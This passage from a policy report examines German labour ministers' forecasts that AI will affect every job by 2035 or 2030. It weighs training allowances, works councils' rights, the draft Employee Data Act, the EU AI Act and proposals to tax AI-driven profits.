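Heil's own ministry later gave an earlier date than he had. Labour Minister Bärbel Bas put it at 2030 at the re:publica digital conference in Berlin, where she said the change would affect the whole world of work. Katja Mast, a state secretary in the ministry, spoke of the end of the decade. Bas resigned in October, and her fellow Social Democrat Alexander Schweitzer took over a day later, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *Steinmeier ernennt Schweitzer zum Arbeitsminister* (2026).

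A date earlier than 2035 is understandable after a year in which the share of firms using AI rose by 11 percentage points. But at that rate, it would take until about 2032 for all firms with at least ten employees to use AI, and adoption usually slows among the last firms. Even if every firm used AI, not every job would involve it. AI could reach jobs sooner through software updates, which can bring it into firms that never decided to adopt it. 2030 is therefore possible if "touched by AI" is defined loosely, but it looks too early for building sites and cleaning firms if people have to work with AI knowingly.

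### Warnings and reassurance about job losses

Bas combined her forecast with reassurance, saying that AI was rebuilding jobs more than cutting them. Karsten Wildberger, the Christian Democratic digital minister in the same government, has been much gloomier. osna.fm's *Germany's Digital Minister Warns of AI‑Driven Job Losses* reports that he urged the country, in an interview with the *Neue Osnabrücker Zeitung*, to prepare for a major wave of job losses. He said AI would take work from programmers, mathematicians and many others, who would need new and meaningful work. He mentioned a universal basic income as part of the answer and hoped that growth from AI would bring in the tax revenue to rebuild the labour market.

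In August 2026, however, the government as a whole saw no systematic job cuts because of AI and no deliberate hiring freeze, and considered fears of AI-driven unemployment unfounded, according to heise online's *KI am Arbeitsplatz* (2026). At the government's digital summit in November, Schweitzer said that the opportunities were much greater than the worries and complained that politicians and business leaders were too often "in minor keys". Weber said there that AI would not reduce the overall need for workers and that the number of highly qualified employees had grown strongly since 2022.

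These positions conflict less than they seem to. Wildberger was referring to future losses, while the August statement described what the government could see at the time. Weber was referring to the total number of jobs, which can stay level while hundreds of thousands of people lose their jobs and others find new ones, as Nahles expects. The disagreement over programmers is harder to reconcile, because Wildberger named them among the losers but IT and information services gain jobs in the IAB's scenario.

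In the IG Metall survey that the DGB reports, 20 percent of works councils had already seen AI lead to job cuts, and 4 percent had seen it create jobs. IG Metall cautions that the answers do not show the net effect on jobs, since a firm counts the same whether it cuts three posts or three hundred.

Even if Wildberger is right, heavy job losses would not bring Heil's forecast closer to coming true. Programmers and mathematicians are among those who use AI most. If many of them lost their jobs, builders, cleaners and drivers would make up a larger share of the workforce, and AI would still have to affect their jobs for the forecast to come true.

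## The policies Heil drew from the forecast

Heil expected that no job would be unrelated to AI. That would give the government a reason to set rules for AI in every workplace and to prepare every worker for it, including workers whose jobs are safe. If AI threatened only a few occupations, the labour ministry could retrain just the people in them.

This conclusion also depends on people still being able to influence how AI changes work. Heil made this point in Dortmund in 2023. He was convinced that AI could improve working life, but Fraunhofer IML quotes him as adding that "we have to actively shape this technology". He wanted his ministry to look abroad for good examples of AI that supported workers' skills, self-determination, safety and health.

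Care work shows why the second premise matters. Heil thought that AI could soon ease the shortage of care workers by taking over paperwork, according to journalmed.de's *Heil*. A nursing home that saves each nurse an hour of paperwork can give that hour to the residents or employ fewer nurses. That choice, and so Heil's hope, depends on staffing rules, budgets and how much say the nurses have.

The ministry gave parliament another reason to act. In its answer of April 2023, the federal government named growing inequality as the main challenge, because firms that use AI more could pull ahead of their competitors, and some workers could pull ahead of others in productivity and pay. Since this concern is about AI spreading unevenly, it would justify helping the people AI reaches last even if Heil's forecast turned out to be wrong.

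### Which policies came first

Most of what Heil did about AI at work began before he made the forecast.

| Policy | When it began | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| AI Observatory | 2020 | Already running when Heil made the forecast |
| Works councils' rights over AI | Law in force from June 2021 | Still the basis for their role in 2024 |
| Employee data law | Promised in the 2021 coalition agreement | Draft of October 2024 never became law |
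| Training allowance (Qualifizierungsgeld) | Bill under way by April 2023 | In force from April 2024 |
| Room for national rules in the EU AI Act | EU negotiations from 2021 | Part of the Act passed in 2024 |

The 2023 forecast cannot have caused the first two policies, and the government had already committed to the data law and the training allowance. At most, the forecast gave Heil a new argument for an agenda he already had. The policies are therefore not evidence of how seriously the ministry took the 2035 date, though that doesn't make the argument a bad one.

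### Further training

When the Christian Democrats asked how the government would respond if AI raised unemployment, the ministry pointed mainly to training. It cited its national strategy for further training, an online platform for finding courses and funding, and the recent reform of basic income support, which gave unemployed and low-qualified people financial incentives to train. It also had a bill in progress to improve support for people already in work.

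That bill created the Qualifizierungsgeld, which replaces part of an employee's wages during training. The employee stays with the firm, the employer pays for the course, and the Federal Employment Agency pays 60 percent of the net wages lost, or 67 percent for parents. Under the law as passed, the course must last more than 120 hours, and at least 20 percent of the firm's employees, or 10 percent in firms with fewer than 250, must need training because of structural change. The firm also normally needs an agreement with its works council or a union.

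A car supplier with 1,000 employees, 300 of whom must learn to build electric motors, fits these conditions well. An insurance company of the same size where 50 claims handlers need a long course on AI does not, because they make up only 5 percent of the staff. A firm that wants to send everybody on a two-day introduction to chatbots doesn't qualify either. The allowance is a sensible policy where upheaval in particular firms threatens jobs, but it is an odd match for Heil's forecast that AI would reach all jobs, in many cases without changing them much.

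Contact with AI is a poor guide to how much training someone needs. The warehouse staff at Aqua Römer who take instructions from the Mary system work with AI all day, but they can probably learn to follow it in an hour. An accountant may need months to learn to check work that AI now does for her. Both jobs count equally towards the forecast. A ministry would do better to allocate its training budget according to how much AI changes people's tasks.

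The forecast doesn't help decide who should pay for training either. Employers have good reason to pay for skills that are useful only in their own firm, such as operating its planning software. They have less reason to pay for general skills that an employee could take to a competitor, so the case for public money is stronger there. It is stronger still for people whose employers rarely train them and who cannot afford a course.

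Germany has a particular problem with this last group. In a 2021 review of adult training there, the OECD found that adults with low basic skills took part much less than others, and that this gap was wider than in many other member countries. The DiWaBe survey showed a similar divide in AI use by qualification. Workers who do not yet use AI are therefore often the ones the training system has also failed to reach. Simply offering more courses would mostly help people who already take them.

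Training itself, at least, has broad support. Deutscher Bundestag's *Zukunft der Arbeit* (2026) reports that Steffen Kampeter, who runs the main employers' association, was among the experts who agreed that continuous training within companies was one of the best ways to prevent job losses and raise productivity. This is easy to agree on because it leaves open who pays and whether employees train during working hours.

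### Works councils' rights over AI

Works councils can influence which AI their employer chooses, and a law that Heil brought in two years before the forecast strengthened their position. *Artificial intelligence and the future of work* (Angene, 2024) describes the law's three main provisions. A works council can more easily call in an expert when it has to assess an AI system. The employer must inform the council about AI while still planning working procedures. The council's rights over guidelines for selecting staff also apply when AI is used to help write them.

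The first of these is probably the most useful in practice. Few elected employee representatives can judge on their own whether a shift-planning system discriminates against part-time workers, and the Bundesregierung itself said that assessing such complex systems was a challenge for them. But works councils have a more powerful right, dating from 1972, to a say over technical equipment that can monitor employees' behaviour or performance, which covers a good deal of AI.

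Angene reports that in early 2024 the government saw no need to change these rights because of AI. That was too complacent, because the right to early information assumes that the employer plans to introduce a system, and many employees use AI that their employer never officially introduced. A works council has little to negotiate about if staff open a chatbot in their browser. In January 2024 the Hamburg labour court rejected an attempt by employee representatives to stop a company from letting its staff use ChatGPT through private accounts.

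Works councils also cover far fewer jobs than AI would under Heil's forecast. Fewer than half of private-sector employees in Germany have one, and they are rare in small firms. A cleaner in a company of eight people may get her route from an AI system without anyone having the right to ask how it works. If AI does affect every job, protections that depend on a works council will exclude many of the workers with the least say over it.

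### The draft Employee Data Act

A general law on employee data could have covered these workers. In October 2024 Heil and the interior minister, Nancy Faeser, also a Social Democrat, presented a draft. According to heise's *How surveillance with AI in the workplace is to be restricted*, it would have let employers evaluate employees automatically and build profiles of them, including with AI, but under rules meant to prevent "comprehensive screening".

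The draft relied heavily on transparency. Employers would have had to label their use of AI and tell employees more about it. Heil and Faeser argued that AI systems can lead to important decisions while remaining a black box to the people affected. For job applicants, the draft was to specify which questions employers could ask, and to allow health examinations and psychological tests only if they were necessary and met recognised scientific standards.

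The draft's limits on surveillance were more concrete. It would have let employers use video surveillance or track employees only for a specific and necessary purpose, for a short time, and either in response to an event or as a random check. More extensive surveillance would have been allowed to prevent crimes or serious breaches of duty, but only with factual grounds for suspicion. The draft would have banned longer-term performance monitoring and surveillance in toilets and changing rooms.

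The draft would also have banned employers outright from using AI to recognise employees' emotions or analyse their messages to work out who gets on with whom. Anyone judging whether an employee had consented freely would have had to consider the employee's dependence on the employer. For example, a warehouse worker who agrees to wear a tracking device because she fears for her job has not agreed freely.

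At Aqua Römer, a company agreement already limits what the employer may do with Mary's data. At a similar warehouse without such an agreement, the draft's ban on longer-term performance monitoring could have given staff legal protection. Of Heil's policies, this one fits his forecast best because it would have protected people who encounter AI without choosing to, whatever their qualifications and whether or not they have a works council.

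Privacy advocates wanted a complete ban on profiling, heise reports, but the draft permitted it. Trade unions had reason to share that concern, since an employee who learned that AI had rated her work would still be subject to the rating. Employers would have faced new duties to inform staff and tighter limits on surveillance, which would have weighed most on small firms without a legal department. Heil and Faeser promised employers legal certainty in return. That promise was only partly convincing, because courts would have needed years to settle the meaning of terms such as "necessary" and "important operational interests".

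The coalition's collapse on 6 November 2024 cut the dispute short, about a month after the draft law appeared. The draft still needed the approval of the cabinet and both chambers of parliament. Germany elected a new Bundestag the following February, and the law had not been passed when Heil left office in May.

### Room for national rules in the EU AI Act

European law covers part of what the draft proposed. The EU AI Act has banned emotion recognition at work since February 2025, except for medical or safety reasons. It also classes many systems used in recruitment and personnel management as high-risk and subjects them to stricter rules.

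Angene writes that the German government supported a clause confirming that member states could protect employees further, because the Act regulates AI systems as products and is not a labour law. The final text includes such a clause, which lets countries adopt rules on employers' use of AI that are more favourable to workers. Without it, an employer might have argued in court that a stricter German law conflicted with EU rules.

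The clause Heil had won allows Germany to make further national rules but does not require it to. The Employee Data Act would have been the obvious way to use that permission, but Heil could no longer pass it after the coalition collapsed. Lawyers had expected further national rules since early 2024, but even then nobody could say when they would come or what they would look like.

### The AI Observatory's part

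The AI Observatory supplies evidence to the people who provide training and enforce rules, but does neither itself. In 2023 the ministry wrote that it wanted to help companies, public authorities and civil society try out AI, and to use what it learned to keep improving training and regulation. It counted the observatory among the measures for doing this. The ministry also paid for OECD research comparing AI's effects on work across countries.

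Regular measurement is a reasonable response to a forecast as uncertain as Heil's. If nobody knows how quickly AI will reach cleaners or bricklayers, it lets a ministry change course before spending its money in the wrong place. But to serve that purpose, the observatory would have to track workers' contact with AI, including contact they do not notice, and compare it with the expected path to 2035. The forecast had no published data behind that year, and so no interim targets to check it against.

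### Training and taxes in 2026

Heil's successor, Bärbel Bas, took the same position. At the re:publica conference in 2026, she moved the date in his forecast forward to 2030, called for regulation, training and a more modern state, and said Germany would not leave its future to "some tech bros". She went further than Heil in arguing that the state should tax away profits from AI, but conceded that the Social Democrats still had to debate this with their coalition partner.

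Alexander Schweitzer, who took over from Bas in October, has announced an online course for early 2027 that will give employees and anyone else interested a basic understanding of AI, as Knauth reported in *Arbeitsmarkt* (2026). The course fits Heil's forecast much better than the Qualifizierungsgeld does, since it is open to everyone, not only to people whose jobs are threatened. The OECD's findings suggest that a voluntary online course won't attract a dishwasher with poor basic skills without a good deal of help from employers.

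Heil was trying to return to top-level politics, and in mid-November he announced that he would run against Lars Klingbeil, the vice-chancellor, for the leadership of the Social Democrats. Schulze (2026), in *Hubertus Heil kandidiert für SPD-Vorsitz*, asked whether Heil himself knew what he stood for. On AI, at least, he has been consistent. In Dortmund he had wanted AI to serve humans and not the reverse, and he now said that it needed clear rules so that people did not end up serving the algorithm or the profits of global technology companies.

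Heil's new argument concerned the welfare state. An interviewer from the newspaper network RedaktionsNetzwerk Deutschland asked him whether companies should pay social contributions on work done by AI. Unternehmen-Heute's *Heil sieht KI als Möglichkeit zur Finanzierung der Sozialsysteme* reports, in indirect speech, his reply that if AI drives economic strength, it will also help to fund the state and the social security system. Heil avoided the question, because his reply could mean either a new levy on AI or that a richer country collects more tax.

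The difference matters because Germany funds its social insurance largely from wages. Employers and employees together contribute roughly 40 percent of gross pay. Suppose an insurance company replaces two clerks, each earning 4,000 euros a month, with software that costs 1,600 euros a month. The social insurance funds lose about 3,200 euros a month. The company saves 9,600 euros in wages and its own contributions, so its profit rises by 8,000 euros. At a tax rate of about 30 percent, the state collects an extra 2,400 euros. That money goes into public budgets, and the insurance funds receive none of it unless politicians transfer it.

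If the two clerks soon find new jobs at similar pay, however, the funds recover their 3,200 euros and the state keeps the extra tax. Heil's optimism therefore depends on what happens to employment and wages. The IAB's scenario, in which the economy grows faster and total employment barely changes after 15 years, supports him. But the Wirtschaftsrat, a business association close to the Christian Democrats, warns that social insurance will come under pressure in the long run if economic output grows much faster than the wages on which people pay contributions, and that the gains may go to foreign AI suppliers. It asks whether the welfare state should still depend so heavily on wages.

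Social Democrats in parliament had already called in September for a fair distribution of the gains from AI, according to *SPD-Fraktion* (2026). Even the Christian Democratic digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, has proposed a tax on revenue generated with AI. But such a tax would become harder to apply as Heil's forecast came closer to being true. A bakery might use AI to order flour, plan shifts and answer customers, and a tax office would have to decide how much of the price of a bread roll came from AI. Once AI plays some part in every job, a tax on AI revenue is hard to distinguish from a tax on all revenue, and taxing profits would be simpler.
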